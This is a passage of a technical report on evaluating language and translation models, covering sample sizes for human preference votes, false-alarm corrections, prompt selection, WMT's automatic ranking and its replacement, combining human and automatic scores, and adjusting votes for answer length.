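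| True win rate, ties dropped | Decisive votes | Comparisons with 35% ties | Hours of rating | Raters' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 7,539 | 377 | $6,031 |
| 55% | 784 | 1,207 | 60 | $966 |
| 60% | 196 | 302 | 15 | $242 |
| 70% | 49 | 76 | 4 | $61 |

These amounts leave out recruitment, platform fees and quality checks. At the same wage, a study that could detect a 55% win rate in each of 23 languages would cost about $22,000. Comparing professional work like that in *GDPval* took an expert over an hour each time, so 1,207 such comparisons would take more than 1,207 hours for one language.

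The developer should choose the smallest difference worth detecting before seeing any votes. If the new model costs more to run and the developer would switch only for a 60% win rate, 302 comparisons are enough. The papers Gehrmann and colleagues read customarily used 100 items. At this tie rate, that would leave 65 decisive votes, which give 80% power only if the true win rate is about 67% or higher.

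The formula also assumes that votes are independent, but three votes on the same prompt are usually correlated, because an unusually good answer will probably win all three. If that correlation is 0.4, the evaluator needs 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 times as many decisive votes, or about 1,411 instead of 784. For the same money, one vote on each of many prompts gives a more precise win rate than three votes on each of a few. Some prompts should still get several votes so that the evaluator can spot careless raters.

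### How sample size mattered across 23 languages

Kreutzer and colleagues show how much the necessary sample size can differ between languages. They compared Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in 23 languages on mArenaHard, a set of 500 machine-translated prompts from arena users. Each model answered every prompt five times. GPT-4o judged the answers, so the results don't include human preferences.

The scores are Aya's win rate minus Qwen's, on a scale from −1 to 1. Aya led by 0.49 on average, but the results ranged from −0.21 in English, where Qwen was ahead, to 0.93 in Hebrew. A few Hebrew prompts were enough for a statistically significant result, but 300 Chinese prompts were too few. In preliminary tests with the smaller GPT-4o mini as judge, even 500 Chinese prompts were too few.

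These answers came from the temperature-1 runs, which exaggerated Aya's lead in the languages that were rechecked. The sample sizes also depend on the judge. When Kreutzer and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with arena votes in 18 languages, agreement was only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The experiment shows that giving every language the same number of prompts can waste votes in one language and leave the comparison undecided in another. Because of these two limits, it doesn't show how many human votes the same comparison would need in Hebrew or Chinese.

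An evaluator could start with a small batch of votes in every language and then collect more where the result is unclear. But testing after each batch and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false winners. It is safer to use the first batch only for planning and calculate the final result from new votes, or to use a statistical method designed for repeated testing.

The prompts can also favour one model. Kreutzer and colleagues translated 250 prompts into another language and back, then compared Aya Expanse 8B with Gemma 2 9B on the original and translated versions. When a larger Aya model translated the prompts, Aya Expanse's average lead rose from 0.18 to 0.32. They suggest that Aya handled translated text better because its training had included such text. A human study in Korean should therefore use prompts that Korean speakers wrote.

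The topic breakdown mentioned earlier, in which Qwen won only the mathematics and puzzles category, covered English, German, French and Chinese. Kreutzer and colleagues also broke down the results in these languages by prompt length, and Qwen tended to win on longer prompts and Aya on shorter ones. The topic and length results may partly be the same finding, since puzzles and technical questions may need longer prompts, and the experiment does not separate length from category.

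A targeted human study could separate them by sampling four groups of prompts: short technical, long technical, short non-technical and long non-technical. Detecting a 60% win rate in each group would take 4 × 302 = 1,208 comparisons. A general study would need about the same number to detect a 55% win rate overall, so the developer would have to choose between a precise overall result and a rough result for each group.

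### False alarms when there are many tests

A screen with five signals in 23 languages involves 115 tests. If two models behaved identically and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the screen would produce about six false alarms on average (115 × 0.05 = 5.75). If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹¹⁵, or 99.7%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 115 tests, a difference counts only if its *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the models were the same, is below 0.05/115 = 0.00043. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but each test needs about 2.4 times as many prompts to detect the same difference with 80% power.

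The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and usually a better choice for a screen, where a false alarm leads only to some extra reading or a small study. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged differences. For a 10% limit, the evaluator sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th one with *k* × 0.10/115. If the 12th-smallest *p*-value is 0.009, below its threshold of 0.0104, and every larger *p*-value is above its own threshold, the evaluator flags the differences with the 12 smallest *p*-values and expects about one to be a false alarm.

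Both methods account only for chance. Two models' answers nearly always differ a little in length, and with enough prompts even a three-word difference will be statistically significant. The evaluator should therefore also decide in advance how large a difference must be to count, such as 20% in length or one percentage point in the rate of wrong-language answers. The human study also needs a correction if it tests many languages. If raters had no real preference in any of 23 languages, testing each one separately would still show a winner in about one of them by chance.

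### Differences that a screen misses

A screen can also miss a difference between two models that people would clearly notice. Machine translation research gives some idea of how often this happens with quality metrics. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that human raters preferred one system in half of the pairs whose BLEU scores did not differ significantly. Raters also saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs whose scores differed significantly but by less than three points.

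*To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) analysed 3,344 pairs of translation systems and found a lower rate of missed differences. Human raters saw a significant difference in 27.4% of the pairs that BLEU failed to separate and in 17.3% of those COMET failed to separate. The two results for BLEU differ so much that an evaluator shouldn't rely on an error rate from someone else's data. Descriptive signals may miss even more differences, because they aren't designed to measure quality.

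Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 20 pairs of models to compare, and that in 8 of them people would prefer one model over the other. The screen catches 75% of these real differences and wrongly flags 25% of the other pairs. It therefore flags 6 of the 8 pairs that differ and 3 of the 12 that don't, so the developer commissions 9 studies instead of 20 and misses 2 real differences.

If each study costs $966, skipping 11 of them saves about $10,600. With 80% power in each study, the developer would detect an average of 6.4 of the 8 differences without the screen and 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 with it. The screen therefore saves about $6,600 for each additional difference missed, which may be worthwhile for minor updates but not for choosing a company's main product.

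The meaning of an unflagged pair also depends on how many pairs really differ. The table uses the same error rates throughout.

| Pairs that really differ, out of 20 | Studies commissioned | Differences missed | Share of unflagged pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 8% |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 16 | 13 | 4 | 57% |

When most pairs of models differ, as they might if the models come from different companies, more than half of the unflagged pairs also differ. A screen is more useful for skipping studies when most pairs are nearly equal, such as successive versions of one model. The developer can check the screen by running human studies on a few randomly chosen unflagged pairs.

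### Sampling each kind of prompt and reweighting

To include enough rare prompts in a study, the evaluator can divide the prompts into groups, called strata, choose a set number at random from each, and then weight each group's results by its share of real use. The strata can be based on the screen, for example by grouping the prompts on which the models' answers differ most in length, or on labels such as topic and language.

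Suppose users send 80% chat, 15% coding and 5% medical prompts. The evaluator can collect 600 votes, and for simplicity, raters always name a winner. The table compares a study that has 200 prompts of each kind with one that has 480 chat, 90 coding and 30 medical prompts, in proportion to use. The margins of error are for 95% confidence.

| Kind of prompt | Share of use | Model A's win rate | Margin, equal numbers | Margin, proportional numbers |
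|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80% | 52% | ±6.9 points | ±4.5 points |
| Coding | 15% | 60% | ±6.8 points | ±10.1 points |
| Medical | 5% | 30% | ±6.4 points | ±16.4 points |
| All, weighted by use | 100% | 52.1% | ±5.6 points | ±4.0 points |

In the study with equal numbers of each prompt type, model A wins 47.3% of the votes and appears to lose. But medical prompts make up a third of the sample and only 5% of real use. Weighting the win rate on each prompt type by that type's share of real use gives model A 52.1% (0.80 × 52% + 0.15 × 60% + 0.05 × 30%). The evaluator can get the same answer by counting each chat vote 2.4 times, each coding vote 0.45 times and each medical vote 0.15 times.

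Sampling equal numbers of prompts from each stratum makes the medical result much more precise and the overall result less precise. A developer who wants to know whether the model is acceptable for medical questions should choose equal numbers. Either design needs some prompts from every stratum, because weighting cannot correct for a kind of prompt that nobody judged.

### Choosing prompts on which the models differ

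Raters produce fewer ties when the two answers are clearly different, so several researchers have tried to automatically find prompts that produce such answers. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) recorded the probability that each model gave to every token of its own answer. For each prompt, it measured how far the two models' series of probabilities diverged, using KL divergence or cross-entropy, and put the prompts with the greatest divergence first. The table compares the number of ties in the top 20% of prompts under this ordering with the number under a random order.

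| Models compared | Ranked by cross-entropy | Ranked by KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 11B and 3B | 51% fewer | 55% fewer |
| Dolly 12B and 7B | 7% fewer | 22% fewer |
| Flan-T5 11B and Dolly 12B | 10% fewer | 1% more |

The method helped most with comparisons between two sizes of the same model, which often ended in ties. It helped less with models from different families, which raters could tell apart more easily.

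In the best case, 55% fewer ties would reduce a tie rate of 35% to about 16%. Detecting a 55% win rate would then take about 930 comparisons instead of 1,207. But these comparisons would all have to come from the top 20% of prompts, so the evaluator would need about 4,650 prompts and both models' answers to all of them. Generating answers is usually much cheaper than paying raters, so this may still save money.

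Boubdir and colleagues also report that their order identified the better model from 20–30% of the votes, while a random order sometimes picked the wrong one. One of their examples is weak because the two Dolly models finished with ratings of 1,403 and 1,397, which implies a win rate of about 51%, so it hardly matters which one an early result put first. The models are also small and old, and the method compares the models' confidence in their words, not what the answers mean.

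Zouhar and colleagues tested other ways of choosing items, using existing human scores for translations and summaries. The table shows how many items each method needed to rank the systems as accurately as a random sample, as a percentage of the random sample's size.

| Items chosen first | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Metric ranks the systems in their usual order | 71% | 71% |
| Outputs differ most from one another | 77% | 89% |
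| Metric scores vary most between systems | 81% | 83% |
| Metric scores are lowest on average | 85% | 74% |

The first method doesn't suit a comparison of only two models, even though it looks best. The metric can rank two models in only two ways, so the method selects prompts on which the model with the higher overall score also scores higher. Raters would see mostly prompts that favour that model. Zouhar and colleagues avoided this problem because they ranked many systems at once.

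When no reliable metric is available, they recommend choosing the items whose outputs differ most, which an evaluator can identify using the embeddings or edit distances from the screen. The other methods depend on the metric's quality. Selecting translations with BLEU or a similar metric gave results no better than a random sample.

They advise against simply choosing the items with the lowest scores. Difficult items tend to take raters longer, and a set chosen because one model did badly on it is unfair to that model. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) found that every automatic estimate of difficulty it tested favoured longer texts. Qwen did better on long prompts in the comparison with Aya, so choosing prompts by estimated difficulty could have helped Qwen.

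### The bias from sampling only where models differ

Selecting prompts where two models' answers differ greatly makes the gap between the models look larger than users would find it. For example, if the models give clearly different answers to 400 of 1,000 prompts and similar answers to the other 600, a study that uses only the 400 omits the prompts where users would see little difference.

| Prompts | A wins | B wins | Ties |
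|---|---|---|---|
| 400 with different answers | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| 600 with similar answers | 15% | 20% | 65% |
| All 1,000 | 31% | 26% | 43% |

A study of only the 400 prompts would show model A leading by 20 points, but its lead across all the prompts is 5 points. The evaluator can avoid this overestimate by including some of the 600 similar prompts and reweighting, as with the topics above. Boubdir and colleagues warn that their method may under-represent prompts on which the models behave alike. They intend it for choosing which prompts to judge first within a budget, rather than which to exclude.

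Two similar answers may also both be wrong. If both models recommend the same dangerous dose, a sample of prompts chosen for differences between the answers will probably leave that prompt out, although the error matters more to patients than any difference in style. Zouhar and colleagues describe a related problem with quality metrics. When a metric misses a type of error and its scores are used to select what human raters see, the raters may never see that error, so nobody discovers that the metric misses it.

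Researchers can reduce some of these problems by combining methods. *Discourse Dependency* (2026), a study of English–Korean translation, ranked documents by how much their translations differed, then took documents from every subject area so that no single area dominated. The resulting sample still favours documents whose translations differ a lot.

*TACTICS* (Bathala, Shrimal and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) selects texts by the rules a translator has to follow. It uses a language model to turn translation style guides into categories such as date formats, currency and brand names, then selects texts so that rare categories are well represented. Because the categories don't depend on the outputs of the systems under test, the same texts can be used to test later systems.

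When humans checked one translation system, they found 18 types of error in about 3,000 segments chosen this way, against 15 in a random sample of 2,874. The random sample missed cut-off text, wrongly formatted numbers and offensive content. The selected segments also separated two English–Hindi systems more clearly. By the usual square-root rule, a random sample would have needed roughly 1.4 to 2.7 times as many segments to separate them equally clearly. In English–French, where human raters found the two systems equal, neither kind of sample showed a false difference.

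However, the selected segments made the overall gap between two systems look much larger. Averaged over four language pairs, the shares of their translations that passed automatic quality checks differed by 1.3 points on random samples and 17.3 points on the selected ones. Bathala and colleagues call their method a "deliberately biased estimator" of average quality and recommend using a random sample alongside it.

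Spending most of the human effort on a selected set of prompts suits a search for errors, but a developer who needs an overall win rate also needs human votes on a random sample. With money for 1,500 comparisons, for example, the developer could use about 1,200 on randomly chosen prompts to detect a 55% win rate and the other 300 on rare or risky prompts. The two results should stay separate unless the developer knows how likely each prompt was to be chosen and can weight the votes accordingly.

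## What happens when automatic scores replace human judgments

An evaluator who is short of money may use an automatic score to pick the best system, or to decide which systems people get to judge. For two years, the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) used automatic scores to decide which systems people would judge. Its organisers collect translations from dozens of systems, pay people to rate them and publish both the human and the automatic results, so anyone can check where the two disagree. WMT's automatic scores come from quality metrics and LLM judges rather than descriptive signals such as length.

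### How WMT ranked systems automatically

In 2024 and 2025 the organisers received more systems than they could afford to have people judge, so they chose among them with an automatic ranking called AutoRank. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe the 2025 version, which used more metrics than the 2024 one and combined them differently. For most language pairs it drew on five scores:

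- GPT-4.1 and Command A, two LLM judges, rated each translation without seeing a human one.
- MetricX and XCOMET, trained metrics like COMET, compared each translation with a human one.
- CometKiwi, another trained metric, saw only the source text and the translation.

For each metric, the organisers took a system's average score, subtracted the median system's score and divided by the difference between the best score and the 25th percentile. They then averaged each system's results across metrics and rescaled them to run from 1 for the best system to the total number of systems for the worst.

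This scaling stops one broken system from distorting the average. Suppose five systems score 90, 88, 86, 80 and 20 on a metric. The 25th percentile is 80, which is 10 below the top score, so the best two systems are 2/10 = 0.2 apart. Dividing by the full range of 70 would put them only 2/70 = 0.03 apart, and the metric would have little influence on which good system came first.

People then judged about 18 systems per language pair. The organisers first took the eight best "constrained" systems (open systems with no more than 20 billion parameters) and filled the remaining places in order of AutoRank. Systems that were not selected kept their automatic rank as their official result. In English–Russian, 22 of the 40 machine systems received no human scores.

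The cut could remove a strong system. For Maasai and Bhojpuri, the organisers had no evidence that the usual metrics worked, so they relied on chrF++, which counts the character and word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. GPT-4.1 came 25th of 27 on chrF++ in Maasai, so nobody judged its translations, although it made the human top ten in all 15 other language pairs. It may have been as bad at Maasai as its chrF++ rank suggested, since human raters gave even the best system less than 10 out of 100. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raters put first, was only eighth on chrF++.

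### What people thought of the automatic winner

The 2025 competition had 60 systems, 36 entered by participating teams and 24 added by the organisers. AutoRank placed Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, first in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. But human raters, who judged 16 language pairs, placed Gemini 2.5 Pro first or tied for first among the machine systems in 14 of them.

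For most language pairs, raters marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. AutoRank had placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every row of this table.

| Translation from English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Best machine system, human score | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place among machine systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2nd |
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 4th |
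| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2nd |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 7th |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5th |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 4th |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | Joint 12th |

Kocmi and colleagues describe Shy-hunyuan-MT's human results as considerably lower than those of the top systems, but the gap varied a lot by language pair. In six of the 14 pairs scored from 0 to 100, it was within two points of the best machine system, and it was the best constrained system in ten pairs. A buyer who trusted AutoRank would have got a good system for Czech or Chinese but a useless one for Egyptian Arabic.

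The Egyptian result arose because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, when the task asked for Egyptian. Human raters gave the five systems that AutoRank placed highest scores between 1.4 and 34.6, and gave GPT-4.1, tenth on AutoRank, 77.0. Metrics such as CometKiwi usually don't take the requested language as an input, so they can reward fluent text in the wrong variety. The prompt for the LLM judges did name the language. In the preliminary results that Kocmi and colleagues published before the human evaluation, the GPT-4.1 judge gave Gemini 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0, which at least put them in the right order.

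### How optimising for a metric inflates the score

Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead in other languages needs a different explanation. According to Kocmi and colleagues, it may come from training. The developers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward, and took the reward from a larger version of XCOMET and an LLM judge. AutoRank used XCOMET too, along with two judges prompted in the same way. The English–Czech scores fit this explanation:

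| Score | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.639 | 0.574 |
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| MetricX (closer to zero is better) | −5.5 | −6.2 |
| Command A as judge | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Human raters | 87.1 | 88.7 |

All three trained metrics favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT, while both LLM judges favoured Gemini, as people did. The trained metrics and the GPT-4.1 judge disagreed in the same way in Italian, Japanese and Russian. Averaging the five scores did not cancel Shy-hunyuan-MT's advantage, because the trained metrics tend to make the same mistakes.

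A developer can get a similar advantage without training. The system generates several candidate translations of each text and keeps the one a metric scores highest, or the one the metric rates most similar to the other candidates. Eleven teams in 2025 reported using the second method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, and nine reported using quality estimation, which scores a translation without a human reference.

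Suppose a system writes eight candidates whose true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the metric's errors have a standard deviation of 4. The metric scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The best of eight values from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the highest-scoring candidate raises the metric score by 7.1 points. True quality accounts for 9/25 of the variance in the scores, so quality rises by 7.1 × 9/25 = 2.6 points. If a second metric had errors of the same size, correlated 0.5 with those of the first, its score would rise by 7.1 × (9 + 8)/25 = 4.8 points.

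| Measured by | Gain from keeping the best of eight |
|---|---|
| The metric that chose the candidate | 7.1 points |
| A related metric | 4.8 points |
| True quality | 2.6 points |

Choosing candidates this way improves the translations, but a related metric exaggerates the improvement and makes rival systems that don't use the method look worse than they are. Laniqo, which used both minimum Bayes risk decoding and quality estimation, had the highest XCOMET score of any English–Italian system in 2025, at 0.63, but people gave it the lowest score of the 18 systems they judged.

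Switching to LLM judges doesn't remove the problem, because developers can use those to choose candidates too. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates candidates one after another by prompting for refinements. LLM judges then compare every pair of candidates, and the system selects the candidate with the most votes. An evaluator who ranks that system with a similar judge will probably overrate it.

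### How WMT changed its method in 2026

In March 2026, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate all the systems at the next conference, WMT26, and that the organisers would no longer use automatic metrics to reduce their number. The WMT26 task page still allows the organisers to leave out obviously broken systems and, if submissions are extremely numerous, to drop the worst unconstrained ones. The organisers also stopped releasing preliminary automatic results.

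To afford this, they adopted dynamic sampling, which uses the human scores collected so far to decide which system people should judge next. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions. In one of the simplest, people first judge every system on five texts. After that, each system's chance of being judged next is proportional to 1 divided by its current rank.

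With 18 systems and 7,200 judgments, an equal split gives each system 400. If the ranks stayed fixed, this rule would give the leader about 2,060 judgments and the last system about 115. A good system that starts badly can still recover because it never stops receiving judgments, whereas a system that AutoRank cut could not.

Zouhar and colleagues simulated the method on 37 past WMT campaigns. They compared each ranking with the one from the complete human scores, using a version of Kendall's tau that counts mistakes near the top more heavily. Averaged over budgets, the correlation was 0.924 with an equal split and 0.951 with sampling by rank. Sampling by rank makes the lower places less accurate, so it is better suited to finding the best system than to describing all of them. The simulation also can't test whether raters become stricter as they see more and more good translations.

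Automatic scores can still help decide which texts people judge first. In the same simulation, starting with the texts that a metric rated hardest, while allowing for the time each text takes, raised the correlation to 0.962. But the systems then had scores on different sets of texts, so the researchers had to estimate each text's difficulty and adjust for it before comparing the systems. When they started with the easiest texts and compared plain averages, the correlation fell to 0.849.

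### When a metric is more reliable than a small human study

Human scores can also be unreliable. In the 2025 competition, raters' scores for the same translations had a correlation of only 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.28 for English–Japanese. A small study with raters who agree this little can easily rank the wrong system first.

Wei and Jia argued in 2021 that a biased automatic metric can identify the better of two systems more reliably than a human study, because it can score many more texts. Suppose system A is truly 1 point better than system B, and the difference between their human scores on a single text has a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 texts, the average difference has a standard error of 2 points, so A comes out ahead only 69% of the time. A metric can score 10,000 texts, which cuts the standard error to 0.2 points if its score differences vary as much as the human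 ones. Even if the metric also underrates A by half a point, A comes out ahead 99% of the time.

If the metric underrates A by 1.5 points instead, it puts B ahead 99% of the time, and scoring more texts only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The human study becomes more accurate as it grows, and correctly puts A ahead 98% of the time with 1,600 texts. A metric is most useful when its bias is small compared with the difference between the systems, but an evaluator can't tell from the metric alone whether it is.

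Past results give some idea of how large a metric difference needs to be. In 2024, Kocmi and several co-authors checked how often people agreed with differences of various sizes. The same check can be applied to the 2025 English–Russian results, where AutoRank ran from 1 to about 40. The 18 machine systems with human scores form 153 pairs, two of which had equal AutoRank values.

| Difference in AutoRank | Pairs of systems | Human scores gave the same order |
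|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 39 | 59% |
| 1 to less than 3 | 30 | 63% |
| 3 or more | 82 | 88% |

For small differences, AutoRank was only slightly better than chance. Some of the disagreements may be the raters' mistakes, since many of these systems had nearly equal human scores. But for 10 of the 82 large differences, AutoRank favoured the system that people scored lower. Six of those involved Claude 4, which people ranked fifth and AutoRank ranked much lower. An evaluator can calculate a threshold like this for any metric, but should use systems similar to the ones under test. A threshold calculated from systems that weren't optimised for the metric will be too low for a system that was.

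### How well LLM judges agree with people now

Kreutzer and colleagues found that LLM judges agreed only weakly with Chatbot Arena voters (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20 to 0.28), but those judges are now old. Arena voters also often disagree with one another, which limits how high alpha could go.

The newest large comparison comes from translation. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces results from WMT26's evaluation of metrics on eight language pairs. The first column below measures how well automatic and human scores agree about whole systems. For each pair of systems, a statistical test gives one *p*-value from the human scores and another from the automatic scores. The measure is 1 minus the difference between these *p*-values, averaged over all pairs of systems. The second column is the correlation between differences in human scores and differences in automatic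 scores on individual texts.

| Automatic score | Agreement on systems | Correlation on individual texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The LLM judge did best on both measures. Surprisingly, chrF, which only counts shared character sequences, produced scores for whole systems that matched human judgments better than the trained metrics' scores did, possibly because developers now optimise for the COMET family and seldom for chrF.

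Tencent also compared its own judge, TransRubric, with ten annotators who had majored in English. Translation experts revised the annotators' scores and averaged them to produce the reference verdicts. On 651 pairs of translations, TransRubric matched the reference 59.9% of the time, while the annotators averaged 54.7% and only three of the ten did better than TransRubric. This is evidence that a good judge can match a single rater, although the low rates also show that these translations were hard for both to tell apart.

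The report also calls TransRubric far more consistent than people, because its scores for one translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across ten runs, against 15.6 across the ten annotators. This comparison is unfair to the annotators because it sets repeated runs of one metric against the opinions of ten different people. Consistent scores can also be wrong, since TransRubric could make the same mistake in every run.

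### Combining a few human votes with many automatic ones

An evaluator can use many automatic scores without trusting them. Suppose an LLM judge compares models A and B on 10,500 prompts, and people vote on 500 of these, chosen at random. Ties count as half a vote for each model.

| Prompts | Model A's win rate, judge | Model A's win rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with human votes | 60% | 54% |
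| 10,000 without | 62% | Unknown |

The judge favours A more than people do, so its 62% is too high. But the judge also liked A slightly less on the 500 prompts than on the others, which suggests that those 500 were a little unfavourable to A by chance. The evaluator can correct the human result for this bad luck:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the other prompts − judge's average on the human-rated prompts)

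The weight λ sets how much of the correction to apply. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 54% + 0.5 × (62% − 60%) = 55%.

Statisticians call the judge's score a control variate, and Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang applied the idea to computer-written text in 2018. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses a recent version, prediction-powered inference, to compare translation systems.

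The method is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance because the human-rated prompts are a random sample, so the difference between the judge's two averages is zero in expectation. If the judge overrates A by ten points on every prompt, the ten points appear in both averages and cancel. If a system's developers optimised for the metric, the inflation in its score also cancels, because it affects both sets of prompts equally.

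The saving depends on *r*, the correlation between the human and automatic verdicts on individual prompts. Let *n* be the number of prompts with human votes and *N* the number without, and let σ_h and σ_j be the standard deviations of the human and judge verdicts. The variance of the estimate is:

λ²σ_j²/*N* + (σ_h² − 2λ*r*σ_hσ_j + λ²σ_j²)/*n*

The first term is the noise in the judge's average on the other prompts. The second is the noise that remains in the human votes after the correction. The variance is smallest when λ = (*r*σ_h/σ_j)/(1 + *n*/*N*), which gives:

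variance = (σ_h²/*n*) × (1 − *r*² × *N*/(*n* + *N*))

Human votes alone have a variance of σ_h²/*n*. The fraction *N*/(*n* + *N*) is always below 1, so the method can multiply the variance by 1 − *r*² at best, however many automatic scores the evaluator collects. With plenty of them, a study that would have needed 1,000 human votes needs roughly this many:

| Correlation on individual prompts | Variance removed | Human votes needed |
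|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

A metric that ranks systems well may still save few human votes if it is poor at judging single answers. Squaring the WMT26 correlations on individual texts suggests that the best LLM judge would save about half the votes (0.736² = 0.54), chrF about a third and COMETKiwi22 about a fifth. These estimates are rough because WMT26 grouped the data differently from the way this formula requires.

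Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024 in which every translation had a human score. They repeatedly hid most of the human scores, estimated the difference between two systems, and checked whether a 95% confidence interval contained the true difference. Intervals based only on an LLM judge were very narrow and contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Intervals combining automatic and human scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were consistently narrower than intervals from human scores alone. MetricX narrowed the combined intervals much more than BLEU did.

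The method requires people to vote on a random sample of the prompts. If the prompts were chosen because the models differ on them, the votes need reweighting. Both models should answer the same prompts. When Gao and colleagues used different prompts for each model, the variance rose in nearly every comparison and more than doubled in three of the six datasets. With few human votes, the usual formula can make the confidence interval too narrow, partly because the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same votes. Gao and colleagues found a permutation test more reliable for small samples.

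The combined estimate is "unbiased" only relative to what the raters would have said about all the prompts, so if the raters are wrong, the estimate is wrong too. After the 2025 competition, a translation researcher checked some of the English–Serbian ratings and found correct passages marked as errors and non-existent words left unmarked. Serbian has two alphabets, and the task asked for Cyrillic. Raters had marked every word in some Latin-alphabet translations as an error, then given them scores anywhere from 10 to 90, and no automatic score can correct for instructions applied so inconsistently.

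### Applying these lessons to descriptive signals

Word counts and language checks can mislead an evaluator who uses them to exclude systems, even though they don't rank systems by quality and so can't pick the wrong winner as AutoRank did. The WMT25 organisers ran the language identifier fastText on all the translations and looked for systems with more than 10% of outputs in the wrong language. This check flagged 13 systems for Serbian in the Latin alphabet, often because fastText misidentified the text as Croatian or Bosnian. When the organisers converted the same translations to Cyrillic, fastText identified them as Serbian. The flags for Marathi were more serious because some of those translations did contain Hindi.

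A descriptive signal also becomes less informative once a developer optimises for it. A model trained to keep its answers under 200 words will pass a length check even if it leaves out the wrong things.

However, descriptive signals can replace the judge in the formula above, which works with any number that correlates with the votes. The correlation can be negative, because λ then becomes negative too. If the difference in length between two answers has a correlation of 0.3 with the votes, counting words on thousands of extra prompts saves up to 9% of the human votes at almost no cost. This gives neither model an advantage for length, because the correction still averages to zero. The raters' own preference for long answers remains in the win rate.

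## Separating length and style from quality in preference votes

Suppose the screen shows that model A writes much longer answers than model B, and raters then prefer A. The extra words may have been useful, or raters may like long answers regardless of what the extra words add. Another factor, such as the type of prompt, may also explain both the length and the preference.

The third case is easy to miss. Suppose heavy training on code makes A better at coding and also makes its answers to coding prompts longer. The table shows how often A wins in 1,000 invented votes, none of them ties.

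| Prompts | A's answer is longer | A's answer is not longer |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70% of 400 votes | 70% of 100 votes |
| Other | 50% of 100 votes | 50% of 400 votes |
| All | 66% of 500 votes | 54% of 500 votes |

Within either type of prompt, length makes no difference to how often A wins, even though A seems to win more often overall when it writes more. An evaluator who has labelled the prompts by type can check this. Refusals cause a similar problem because they are short and usually lose, but their length is not the reason they lose.

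### Adjusting votes with a regression

The usual way to adjust votes for length is a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a win. If *p* is the probability that A wins, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the regression is:

log-odds that A wins = model term + coefficient × length difference

The length difference is the length of A's answer minus the length of B's, divided by the standard deviation of these differences across prompts. The evaluator should not subtract the mean difference, because zero has to stand for equal length. The model term then gives A's log-odds of winning when both answers are equally long.

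Suppose the model term is 0.1, the length coefficient is 0.5 and A's answers are on average 0.8 standard deviations longer. At that difference, the log-odds of A winning are 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so A wins 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62% of the time. At equal length, the log-odds are 0.1 and A wins about 52% of the time. By this estimate, most of A's lead is associated with its longer answers.

| A's length minus B's, in standard deviations | Log-odds | A's predicted win rate |
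|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.3 | 43% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 1.6 | 0.9 | 71% |

The regression can separate the two terms only because the length difference varies from prompt to prompt. If A's responses were always longer than B's by about the same amount, all the votes would come from one row of the table. A model term of 0.5 with no effect of length would then fit the votes equally well.

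The adjusted win rate is also less precise than the raw one. With an average difference of 0.8 standard deviations, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the model term by roughly 1 + 0.8² = 1.64. Detecting a 52.5% win rate takes 3,136 decisive votes by the earlier sample-size formula, and about 5,100 with the adjustment. The 784 votes needed to detect a 55% win rate are therefore too few to show whether A would still lead at equal length.

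### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

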